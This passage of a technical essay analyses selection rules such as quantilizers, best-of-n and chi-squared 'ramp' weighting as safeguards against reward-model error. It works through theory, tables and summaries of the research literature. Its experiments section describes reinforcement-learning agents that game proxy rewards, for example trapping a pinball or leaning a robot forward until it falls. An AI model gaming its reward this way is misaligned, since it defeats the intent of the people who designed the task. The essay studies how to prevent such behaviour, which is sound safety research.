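| Losses up to L, gains of any size | Optimising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest score minus L, or average score minus k |
| Losses and gains of any size | Imitating | Average score minus k |

Taylor's guarantee covers only hidden losses, and Carey extends it to hidden gains of up to h. Adding h to every score makes the hidden term a pure loss again, but raises its average under the reference policy from k to k + h. The extra h is also divided by q, so the guarantee falls by h(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the deduction from the average score is 0.2 without hidden gains and 1.1 if gains of up to 0.1 are possible. Even a small allowance for gains can therefore make the guarantee useless.

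If losses cannot exceed L, every strategy is guaranteed at least its average score minus L, so a designer relying on that limit might as well choose the highest-scoring output. The designer could instead imitate the demonstrations and lose at most k. A quantilizer falls between these two strategies and has a worse guarantee than optimising. It never returns low-scoring outputs, which could have large hidden gains. Those gains would keep the reference policy's average loss acceptable even if every other output had a hidden loss of L. The quantilizer would then lose the full L without getting the highest score.

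If hidden losses and gains are both unbounded, any departure from imitation can be disastrous. Suppose people choose A and B equally often, and a system chooses A 60% of the time. If A has a hidden loss of 2M and B a hidden gain of 2M, the two cancel in the demonstrations, which therefore look adequate. The system loses 0.4M on average, and M can be arbitrarily large.

Taylor recognised the same difficulty. MIRI reports that quantilizers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, because a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them. Taylor's limit on the absolute error avoids this problem, because gains and losses no longer cancel. Under that limit, M in the example could be at most half of k. A designer choosing among chatbot answers can reasonably hope that such a limit holds, but this is harder to defend for an AI whose everyday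 actions have large and unpredictable consequences.

### Choosing q

Lowering q raises the average score of the selected outputs, but it also raises k/q. The best q makes the difference between them as large as possible. Let a be the cut-off score. Letting in a few more outputs that score a improves the guarantee if a is above the current guarantee and worsens it if a is below, so at the best q the two are equal. It follows that

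average of max(0, s − a) under the reference policy = k.

The designer should lower the cut-off until the average amount by which scores exceed it, counting zero for those below it, equals the average hidden cost. For scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| Average hidden cost k | Best q | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost k/q | Guaranteed true reward |
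|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 3.02 | 0.30 | 2.72 |

It is much safer to set q too high than too low. If k is 0.01, a q of 0.1 still guarantees 1.65, while a q of 0.001 guarantees only −6.6.

The same condition shows when one of the extremes is best. If the average score is no more than k above the lowest possible score, imitation is best because selection has too little to gain. If a single output has the top score, the designer should always return it when its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by its lead over the next score, is at least k. This always holds when k = 0, but otherwise the reference policy must fairly often produce an output that scores clearly higher than the rest.

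If there are only losses and none exceeds L, the average hidden cost cannot exceed L either, so reducing q below k/L adds no risk in the worst case. The choice is then between a moderate quantilizer and taking the top score.

All of this requires a value for k. *Embedded Agency* sets q by dividing the average error by an acceptable level of risk, but raises the problem of how to estimate the error and choose the risk level. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) sets a threshold based on the share of states whose observed reward is corrupt. Its agent visits every state, then settles at random in one whose observed reward is above the threshold. For rewards between 0 and 1, the recommended threshold is one minus the square root of the corrupt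 share, which is 0.8 when 4% of states are corrupt.

Another option is to measure the error rather than guess it. People check a random sample of the reference policy's outputs, and a statistical inequality called a generalisation bound turns the sample's average error into an upper limit on k. This limit may be too loose to be useful. If people check 1,000 answers and find no dangerous mistakes, the 95% confidence upper limit on the rate of such mistakes is still about 0.3%, so a 0.01-quantilizer could make them up to 30% of the time. For chatbot answers, checking a sample of the quantilizer's own outputs would be more informative. The indirect bound is more valuable when producing the selected outputs would itself be dangerous.

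### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the rule on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a goal as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy was its average forward lean. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, a known trick for scoring points.

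The demonstrations were 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, about 3,800 at Hopper, and 380 at Video Pinball. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the top fraction q of these attempts, ranked by proxy reward, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy, using five random seeds for each quantilizer.

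Reinforcement learning earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward on all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than reinforcement learning on every task, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. On Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, while quantilizers with larger values of q differed little from it. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

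The results also don't match the theory well. Only Video Pinball meets the condition that the hidden term is never a gain, yet the clearest success was on Hopper. Carey notes that the networks had only samples of human play and imitated them imperfectly. The amount of data may matter a lot, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 attempts on Hopper, nine on Mountain Car, and four on Video Pinball. These experiments are good evidence against maximising a poor proxy, but they only weakly support quantilizing over imitating. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tries other ways of hedging the choice of output for text, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) does so for robots.

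### Unequal uncertainty

A quantilizer uses the scores only to rank outputs. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and have the same score, it treats them alike, even if the designer knows that one score is far less reliable. Markowitz allocation would use that knowledge to favour the output with the more reliable score.

One remedy is to adjust the scores before ranking them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, and picks the response with the highest adjusted score. A quantilizer could use the same adjusted scores. Its guarantee would then depend only on the part of each hidden cost that the penalty fails to cover. That part averages no more than k. The adjustment also lowers the scores, so it helps only if the penalties fall mainly on outputs that are overrated.

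The forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* raises the question of whether to avoid the highest scores, if they are the most suspicious, by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles or always returning the output at the 99th. Both options have a worse worst case than sampling from the whole top tenth. Sampling from that 9% of the distribution raises each output's probability by a factor of about 11, compared with 10 for the whole top tenth, and also gives up the highest scores. Always returning a single output raises its probability far more.

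A quantilizer chooses at random because the designer doesn't know where the errors are. One of the replies points out that if the designer knows how true rewards and errors are distributed, there is a best percentile, which the designer should always choose, although the calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions.

### The limited-bits objection

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = 0.000001. Critics have therefore argued that a quantilizer is little more than an ordinary optimiser whose choice can be only that many bits long.

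The critics argue that a quantilizer and an optimiser with a limited output length can match each other's scores. Suppose the reference policy picks plans at random, favouring short descriptions, so that an n-bit plan has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a q of about 2⁻ⁿ then scores at least as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, in a long, fixed list of random draws from the reference policy, roughly one in every 1/q entries is in the top fraction q. The first of these is usually near position 1/q, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits to name. An optimiser that can output only a position on the list can therefore match the quantilizer. The critics conclude that if limiting the length of an AI's output does not make it safe, neither does quantilizing.

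The equivalence holds for scores but not for hidden costs. A short description can specify a drastic plan that a person would almost never carry out. An optimiser choosing among all short descriptions might find that plan, while a quantilizer based on human behaviour could make it at most 1/q times as likely as it is under human behaviour. In the second half of the argument, the optimiser is safe to a similar degree only because its list comes from the reference policy. An optimiser that takes the best of the first n entries on a fresh list is doing best-of-n. The objection shows that log₂(1/q) is a fair measure of how hard a quantilizer optimises, and that any safety comes from the reference policy.

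### Where the reference policy comes from

The main problem with quantilizers, according to Taylor and colleagues (2016), is that they need a reference policy from which a random draw is safe, but a random draw from the top 1% is likely to solve the task. These requirements are hard to meet together because the inequality that limits harm also limits success. If the reference policy solves a task once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in ten thousand. Making success likely would require a q near one in a million, and the worst-case hidden cost would then be a million times k.

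The problem is smaller when language models do everyday tasks, because the reference policy is the model itself, people have already seen many of its answers, and a good answer is often among the first hundred. But if the reference policy almost never accomplishes a task, such as curing cancer, a quantilizer with a meaningful guarantee would almost never accomplish it either.

Applying a quantilizer repeatedly can also weaken the guarantee. A system that writes ten sentences and applies a 0.5-quantilizer to each can make a particular text up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. If the harm comes from how the sentences combine, the hidden cost can rise by the same factor. If the choices are independent and their costs add up, the hidden cost at most doubles. Applying one quantilizer to the complete text limits the increase to a factor of 1/q without either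 assumption, but the designer must then generate and score whole texts.

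## Which selection rule suits which kind of error?

Quantilizers, Markowitz allocation and several related rules each maximize the average score under some limit on how far the returned outputs can depart from the reference policy. They measure that departure differently, and each measure suits a particular assumption about the reward errors.

### Three limits on the same problem

Let p(y) again be the probability of output y under the reference policy, and w(y) its probability under the selection rule. Under the reference policy, the density ratio t(y) = w(y)/p(y) averages 1, and the average of t(y)s(y) is the rule's average score. With no limit on t, the rule with the highest average score always returns the highest-scoring output. Three common limits on t each give a different rule.

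| Limit | Best rule | Density ratio of an output with score s |
|---|---|---|
| t can be at most 1/q | Quantilizer | 1/q above the cut-off, 0 below it |
| Penalty of β times the KL divergence | Exponential weights | Proportional to exp(s/β) |
| Penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence | Ramp | max(0, s − λ)/β |

The quantilizer's place in the table follows from Taylor's argument about capped probabilities. The exponential weights are a standard result, which Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, states for both a KL penalty and a fixed KL budget. The ramp takes a few more steps to derive. The designer chooses t to maximise the average, under the reference policy, of

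t(y)s(y) − (β/2)(t(y) − 1)².

Adding a little probability to output y raises the average score at the rate s(y) and the penalty at the rate β(t(y) − 1). As in Markowitz's problem, the difference between these rates must be the same for every output that the rule can return. Calling this common value λ + β gives

s(y) − β(t(y) − 1) = λ + β, and therefore t(y) = (s(y) − λ)/β.

An output that scores below λ would need a negative probability, so it gets probability zero. The threshold λ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. With a KL penalty, the same argument shows that t rises exponentially with the score.

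When every individual output is very improbable, best-of-n has a density ratio of nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which depends only on the output's rank. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence at order 1 and the chi-squared divergence at order 2. If scores s are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density ratio of best-of-n is proportional to sⁿ⁻¹, which is the best response to the penalty of order n/(n − 1). The ratio therefore rises linearly with the score for best-of-two and resembles exponential weights when n is large.

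Hsu and colleagues argue that exponential weights suit prompts where high scores are rare, and that linear weights suit prompts where many outputs score near the maximum. But their formula for linear weights leaves out the threshold λ and makes t proportional to 1 + s/β. Exponential weights need no threshold because adding a constant to every score cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, but the constant doesn't cancel with linear weights. For evenly spread scores, the formula without a threshold never favors high scores more strongly than best-of-two, however small β is. With the threshold, linear weights concentrate on the top score as β shrinks. Some of the caution that Hsu and colleagues attribute to the chi-squared penalty therefore comes from the missing threshold.

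### When the ramp is a Markowitz allocation

For independent errors and no short sales, Markowitz allocation gives each output a probability of max(0, s(y) − b)/(gσ²(y)), where g is the risk aversion, σ²(y) the error variance and b the baseline. Suppose that the error variance is inversely proportional to the output's probability under the reference policy, so that σ²(y) = v/p(y) for some constant v. The variance of the whole allocation is then

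w′Sw = Σ w(y)²v/p(y) = v Σ p(y)t(y)² = v(1 + chi-squared divergence).

The last step holds because t averages 1. Markowitz's penalty of (g/2)w′Sw therefore differs only by a constant from a chi-squared penalty with β = gv. Substituting the variances into the Markowitz formula gives

w(y) = p(y) max(0, s(y) − b)/(gv),

which is the ramp with b as its threshold. Measuring risk from the reference policy gives the same allocation. The mixture with the least error variance weights each output by 1/σ²(y), and with these variances that mixture is the reference policy itself.

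Training on samples from the reference policy could produce errors of roughly this kind. Suppose a reward model learns from M such samples, each with a noisy rating, and scores an output by averaging that output's ratings. Output y appears about Mp(y) times. If one rating has variance u, the average has a variance of about u/(Mp(y)), which equals v/p(y) with v = u/M. An output ten times rarer has ten times the error variance. Doubling the training data halves v, which halves β for a designer with a fixed g and permits harder selection.

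Real reward models score a long answer by generalising from training answers with similar features, rather than by keeping a separate average for each output, because the same long answer almost never appears twice in the data. The error in a score depends on how well the data covered those features, and similar answers share errors, so the errors aren't independent. The ramp treats exact paraphrases sensibly, since splitting an output into two equally scored versions, each with half the probability, leaves their total weight unchanged. But it can't represent an error shared by a whole style of answer, such as overrating long answers.

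*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general case for the chi-squared penalty. In its setting, both answers in every training comparison come from the reference policy, so the reward model has little evidence about answers that this policy rarely gives. A KL penalty does too little to discourage moving towards them. Suppose a rule raises the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 1% and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs equally. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. The researchers built a training method on this penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a widely used algorithm. The method's guarantee requires the reference policy to cover the good policy it is compared with, whereas less conservative methods generally need the data to cover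 every policy the training might produce.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) extends the idea to agents that take many actions in sequence. It applies the chi-squared penalty to how often the agent reaches each combination of situation and action, and proves that optimising a proxy reward with this penalty can improve the true reward.

### The error assumption behind each limit

A selection rule's average score overstates its average true reward by the average of t(y)e(y) under the reference policy. The largest possible gap depends on what the designer knows about the errors.

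| Known limit on errors under the reference policy | Largest possible overstatement | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error of at most k | k times the largest t | Quantilizer |
| Average squared error of at most ε² | ε times the square root of the average of t² | Ramp |
| Average of exp(e/β) of at most 1 | β times the KL divergence | Exponential weights |

The bound for squared errors is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The worst case occurs when each output's error is proportional to its density ratio. For a given average of t², the ramp has the highest average score, so some ramp has the best guarantee.

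*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the condition for the KL penalty. The paper treats a penalty as an imaginary opponent who can change the rewards within limits, and works out those limits for the KL divergence and a family of related measures. Against exponential weights, the opponent does the most damage by overstating each output's reward by β log t(y). Subtracting these errors leaves every output with the same true reward, so moving probability between outputs cannot help.

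These assumptions differ widely in how large an error they allow on a rare output. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and k, ε and β are all 0.1. A limit on the average absolute error allows its score to be too high by 100,000. A limit on the average squared error allows 100, and the KL condition allows only about 1.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first two limits permit any possible error on that output. Exponential weights therefore suit a designer who believes that even very rare outputs have modest errors. The KL condition also does not allow the average error to be positive, so underestimates elsewhere must balance the overestimates.

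None of these assumptions describes independent normal errors of equal size. If true rewards are also normal, with the same prior for each output, the output with the highest score is the best choice, and any limit on the density ratio lowers the expected reward. The penalties are useful when the designer can bound the errors but doesn't know which outputs they affect.

### A comparison with evenly spread scores

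The rules are easy to compare when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A ramp that starts a distance a below the top score has an average score of 1 − a/3, an average squared density ratio of 4/(3a), and a largest density ratio of 2/a. Best-of-n has an average score of n/(n + 1) and a largest density ratio of n. Its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), according to a table in Mroueh, so its average squared density ratio is n²/(2n − 1). A quantilizer has an average score of 1 − q/2, and its average squared and largest density ratios are both 1/q.

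The table compares, on three measures of distance, each rule with the same quantilizer, which samples from the top quarter. Some values of n are fractions because n is chosen to make the distances exactly equal.

| Rule | Average squared density ratio of 4 | Largest density ratio of 4 | KL divergence of 1.39 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz ramp | 0.889 | 0.833 | 0.899 |
| Best-of-n | 0.882 (n ≈ 7.5) | 0.800 (n = 4) | 0.908 (n ≈ 9.8) |
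| Quantilizer (q = 1/4) | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Exponential weights | 0.875 | 0.765 | 0.908 |

Every rule except best-of-n ranks first under the limit it was designed for. Best-of-n never ranks first, but at equal KL divergence it falls short of exponential weights by less than 0.001. Comparing selection rules at equal KL divergence therefore favours exponential weights and best-of-n before anyone measures the true reward.

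These average scores don't yet account for errors. Suppose the designer knows only that the average absolute error is at most 0.05, and tunes each rule for the best guarantee. The quantilizer then guarantees a true reward of 0.68, the ramp 0.63 and best-of-n 0.60. If the designer instead knows that the average squared error is at most 0.05², the ramp guarantees 0.804, best-of-n 0.799 and the quantilizer 0.796. In this example, using a quantilizer when a ramp would be better lowers the guaranteed reward by less than 0.01, while the opposite mistake lowers it by about 0.05. A designer who is unsure which assumption holds therefore has some reason to prefer the quantilizer.

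### How close any rule can come to the best policy

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for the case where the designer knows the average squared error. The theory compares a selection rule with a good policy, called the comparator, which might return only excellent answers. The rule's regret is the comparator's average true reward minus the rule's. The comparator's coverage, C, is its density ratio averaged over its own outputs, which equals its squared density ratio averaged over the reference policy's outputs. A low C means the reference policy already produces the comparator's outputs fairly often.

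No selection rule can guarantee a regret below

(1/4)ε√C,

for any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows. The limit applies however many outputs the rule draws. A simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose the reference policy's outputs fall into C equally likely groups, all with the same score. In one group, the true reward is higher than the score by ε√C, and everywhere else the score is exact. The average squared error is then (1/C) × ε²C, or ε². A comparator that returns only outputs from the good group gains ε√C, but the scores give no clue about which group that is. Whatever the rule does, the good group could be one to which it gives a probability of at most 1/C. More sampling doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the scores.

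#### Best-of-n

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + ε√n.

The C/n term reflects the chance that n draws include nothing as good as the comparator's outputs, and it falls as n grows. The ε√n term is the loss from errors, which can grow with n because the density ratio of best-of-n can be as large as n. The bound is lowest, at about (Cε²)^(1/3), when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3).

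With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, this means about 2,150 draws and a regret of around 0.05, while ε√C is 0.01. At a million draws, ε√n reaches 1, the whole range of the reward. Better reward models also help best-of-n less than they could, because dividing ε by 1,000 divides the lower limit on regret by 1,000 but the bound for best-of-n by only 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that both weaknesses come from best-of-n itself rather than from a loose calculation. For any n, some reward errors make the regret of best-of-n grow like ε√n, and others make it at least about ε^(2/3), again leaving out logarithms. These are worst cases, so best-of-n need not decline with every reward model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that, for bounded true rewards with independent errors, how often very large errors occur determines whether best-of-n keeps improving, levels off, or falls back to the reference policy's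 average.

The weakness arises partly because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If every score lies between 0.500 and 0.501, best-of-100 can still make the top output 100 times as likely, which risks large errors for a gain of at most 0.001 in score. A ramp with β = 1/18, the value that gives an average squared density ratio of 4 in the table above, would change each output's probability by less than 2%. The ramp moves far from the reference policy only when the scores differ enough to justify it.

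Best-of-n does much better when the comparator's largest density ratio is small, not only its average. With the right n, its regret is at most about ε times the square root of that largest ratio. This condition often holds for tasks with right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the policy that returns only its correct answers makes each of them exactly 20 times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 20. Best-of-n is then close to the best possible if the designer can choose n well.

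#### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, returns outputs according to the ramp, or very nearly so. It works in four steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ for which the average of max(0, s − λ)/β over these outputs is 1.
3. Draw new outputs one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its density ratio, max(0, s − λ)/β, divided by the largest ratio possible.
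4. Return the first accepted output. If N draws in a row fail, return one further draw without testing it.

In the example of evenly spread scores with β = 1/18, the threshold is 2/3 and the largest density ratio is 6. The algorithm never accepts an output that scores below 2/3. It accepts a score of 0.9 with probability 0.7 and a score of 1 every time, and it needs six draws on average. It doesn't need to calculate the probability p(y) of any output, because it draws outputs from the reference policy.

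The regret bound for the exact ramp has a short proof. Let D be the ramp's average squared density ratio under the reference policy; C is the same quantity for the comparator.

- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the comparator's average true reward exceeds its average score by at most ε√C.
- By the same inequality, the ramp's average score exceeds its average true reward by at most ε√D.
- The ramp has the highest penalised score of any policy, so the comparator's average score exceeds the ramp's by at most (β/2)(C − D).

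Adding these gives a regret of at most ε√C + ε√D + (β/2)(C − D). Whatever D is, ε√D − βD/2 is never more than ε²/(2β), so

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

A large β keeps the rule too close to the reference policy to match the comparator, and a small β exposes it to reward errors. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which gives a regret of at most 2ε√C and matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 100 and ε = 0.001, regret is at most 0.02.

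The designer has to choose β without knowing ε or C exactly, but a β that is twice or half the ideal value only raises the bound from 2ε√C to 2.25ε√C. For best-of-n, no choice of n achieves this rate in general, even if the designer knows both ε and C.

The algorithm's bound also holds for every sufficiently large N, so its performance can fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. However, it needs more draws than best-of-n at its best setting, on the order of 10,000 compared with about 2,150 when C = 100 and ε = 0.001. Part of this sampling is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues prove that any rule with fewer than about 1/ε draws can have a regret of around 1/N.

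A KL penalty, which produces exponential weights, has neither advantage. For some problems, no value of β brings its regret close to the lower limit. Rejection sampling from the weights can also require about exp(1/β) draws when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1, compared with about 10 for the ramp.

The second step of the algorithm gives each of the N candidates a weight of max(0, s − λ)/(Nβ). This is Markowitz's allocation without short sales when errors are independent with equal variance σ² and gσ² = Nβ. A designer who applied Markowitz's formula directly to a batch would probably hold gσ² constant while drawing more candidates, which would reduce β and concentrate the weight on a smaller share of the candidates. With evenly spread scores and gσ² = 1, the average squared density ratio rises from about 9 for 100 candidates to about 94 for 10,000. It rises much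 faster for best-of-n, from 50 to 5,000, but the protection still weakens as the batch grows. Increasing g in proportion to the number of candidates would avoid this by keeping β constant.

### Measuring success by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different ranking because they measure success differently. They point out that people usually judge open-ended answers by comparing them, so the numerical size of the true reward may mean little. Multiplying every score by ten would also change the squared error but not the answer best-of-n returns.

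They therefore measure a rule by its win rate, the chance that its output is better than a random draw from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two such draws is better. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the lowest possible regret, up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n can still get worse when n is too large.

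Their remedy is to maximise the average score minus a penalty on density ratios above 1/q. The penalty subtracts the maximum possible reward for each unit of probability above the cap. Moving that probability there can't raise the average score by more than this, so the best policy stays within the cap and samples from the top fraction q. This makes the remedy a quantilizer, although they present it as a form of best-of-n. With q fixed, its regret bound doesn't get worse as the number of draws increases.

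This result fits the earlier comparison because each comparison is either right or wrong, which makes the rate of disagreement an average absolute error, and a cap on the density ratio is the natural protection against such errors. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared ramp can do worse than their rule by any factor, even with the best β for each problem. One likely reason is that the ramp responds to the size of score differences, while a win rate depends only on the order of the scores.

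When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each score equals its percentile, so the average scores in the table above for best-of-n and the quantilizer are also win rates as judged by the reward model. These win rates hold for any distribution of scores without ties.

Win rate is a reasonable standard for choosing between two acceptable summaries or poems, but a poor one when a few outputs could do serious harm, because it counts a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one each as a single loss. Sriraman and Block accept that a small rate of disagreement doesn't guarantee a high average true reward. A designer worried about rare but severe failures should therefore rely on the theory for average reward, where best-of-n has the weaker guarantee.

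### When repeated scores would differ

So far, each output has had one fixed score. Some evaluations are noisy, so scoring the same option again can give a different result. For example, a robot's plan may succeed or fail by luck, and a language model used as a judge may give the same answer a different score. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, studied noisy evaluations in a search method that repeatedly tests a sample of solutions, keeps the top percentage, and draws the next sample from solutions similar to those it kept. They showed that this method favours solutions with a high quantile of results instead of a high average. Their alternative, Proportional CE, effectively optimises the average.

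Suppose plan A always earns 1, while plan B earns 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. A earns more on average (1 versus 0.5). If each plan gets half the tests, 2.5% of all results are 10s, all from B, so a rule that keeps the top 2% keeps only B. Weighting the plans in proportion to their results gives A twice B's share after one round and four times its share after two.

A quantilizer or best-of-n that uses a single noisy score per output has the same bias towards erratic options, and so do exponential weights. With β = 0.1, zero-mean, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises an option's average weight by about 65%.

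The ramp avoids the bias toward noisy options only when its threshold lies below every score. The weight is then a linear function of the score, so the noise cancels out and an option's average weight depends only on its average score. If the threshold cuts off some scores, noise can still raise a weight but cannot push it below zero, so noisy options gain again. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a ramp that leaves nothing out selects options with an average score of at most 2/3, the same as best-of-two. To select more strongly without the bias, the designer would need to score each option several times and average the results, or lower the scores of the noisier options before applying the rule.

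## Does spreading probability help when only one output is delivered?

The quantilizer, the ramp and Markowitz allocation all spread probability over several outputs, but a user usually receives only one answer. An investor with half their money in each of two assets owns some of both, so gains on one can offset losses on the other. If a coin toss chooses between two answers, the user receives only one, and the other can't make up for it if it is bad.

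Suppose two answers have the same expected true reward and independent errors with variance σ². An investor who could hold half of each would face a variance of σ²/2. The user faces σ² whichever way the coin lands. More generally, let output i have an expected true reward of μᵢ, a variance of vᵢ and a probability of wᵢ. If the errors are independent, the policy value, or average true reward, has variance

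Σ wᵢ²vᵢ,

while the reward that a single user receives has variance

Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)², where μ̄ = Σ wᵢμᵢ.

Diversification works for investors because the first formula squares the weights, so two weights of one half count for only a quarter each. The second formula doesn't square the weights, and it adds a term for the uncertainty about which output will be delivered, so its result can never be lower than the smallest vᵢ.

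Spreading probability doesn't raise the expected reward either. The expected reward μ̄ is a weighted average of the μᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A designer who knows the posterior means (the expected true rewards after shrinkage) can therefore maximize expected reward by always returning the output with the highest posterior mean.

Risk aversion about the reward that the user receives does not give the designer a reason to randomise. The designer can represent risk aversion by assigning each reward r a utility u(r) that penalises low rewards as heavily as they like. The expected utility of a random choice is the weighted average of the outputs' expected utilities, so at least one output does at least as well on its own. A cautious designer might prefer a dependable answer to one with a slightly higher mean reward, but would then return the dependable answer every time.

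### Three candidates

Suppose true rewards have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a reward model scores three candidates with independent normal errors.

| Candidate | Score | Error variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Mean divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.375 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.4 |

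Dividing each raw score by its error variance gives the same ratios as the last column, because the prior mean is 0. A Markowitz allocation with a baseline of 0 makes each output's probability proportional to its ratio, so A gets 6%, B 52% and C 42%.

| Rule | Expected true reward | Standard deviation of the policy value | Standard deviation of one user's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (always A) | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
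| Quantilizer on the top two scores (A or B) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Markowitz allocation | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Highest posterior mean (always B) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Taking the highest score does worst, as the optimizer's curse suggests, because A's score is mostly error. Markowitz allocation raises the expected reward from 0.33 to 0.87. But a designer who knows the error variances could get 1.00 by returning B, so the improvement comes from using those variances. Spreading probability lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and reduces the standard deviation of the policy value from 0.58 to 0.39.

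A quantilizer that ranked the candidates by posterior mean would choose B or C with equal probability. Its expected reward would be 0.90 and the standard deviation of its policy value would be 0.41, so it does about as well as Markowitz allocation when it has the same information. Comparing Markowitz allocation only with rules that ignore the error variances therefore can't show whether diversification helped.

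A single user gains nothing from the lower variance of the policy value. The Markowitz allocation has a 1.2% chance of a policy value below zero, compared with 4.2% for B. But it sometimes returns A and often returns C, so the chance that one user's answer has a true reward below zero is 8.0%, compared with 4.2% for B.

How much is lost also depends on the designer's risk aversion g. If the formula uses the posterior means and variances, the allocation above corresponds to a g of about 5.8. B gets all the probability when g is below 0.6, and A gets none until g exceeds 3.4.

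### Many users and one reward error

The variance of the policy value matters more when a system uses the same policy many times and the errors stay the same. Suppose K users ask the same question, and each receives an independent draw from the Markowitz allocation above. Their average reward has a variance of

0.15 + 0.25/K.

The first term is the variance of the policy value, and the second is the variance from the random draws, which shrinks as users are added. If everyone receives B, the variance is 0.33 (a standard deviation of 0.58) however many users there are. The Markowitz allocation has a standard deviation of 0.63 with one user, 0.52 with two and 0.42 with ten, so spreading gives a steadier average when there are at least two users.

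This advantage requires the same errors to recur. If a thousand users ask unrelated questions with independent errors, always choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean already averages over a thousand errors. If the candidates resemble those above, the standard deviation of the average reward is then about 0.02, so spreading probability within each question lowers expected reward by 0.13 and reduces risk very little. Spreading probability is more promising when an error recurs across prompts and affects one kind of answer, such as a tendency to overrate long answers.

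Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the difference between one recipient and many with an imaginary disease, x-pox. Everyone in a community catches it, and it kills anyone who goes untreated. Only one of the two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal, so no patient can diversify. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves everyone or no one. The agency can diversify across the community by giving each treatment to half the patients, in which case exactly half survive.

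The economist Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. If each treatment is equally likely to work, both policies save half the community on average. The choice then depends on whether losing everyone is more than twice as bad as losing half.

With the three candidates, spreading probability makes the average across users steadier but gives each user worse prospects. B has a higher mean and less risk than a random draw from the Markowitz allocation, so every user who wants a higher reward and dislikes risk would prefer B. Spreading can still be sensible when failures do more damage together than separately. If a coding assistant always recommends the same encryption routine and the routine has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it in every program at once. Recommending several sound routines would limit the damage. Spreading is harder to justify for recipes, where it would mean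 accepting worse recipes on average to avoid a day when all of them disappoint.

### Aversion to bad policy values

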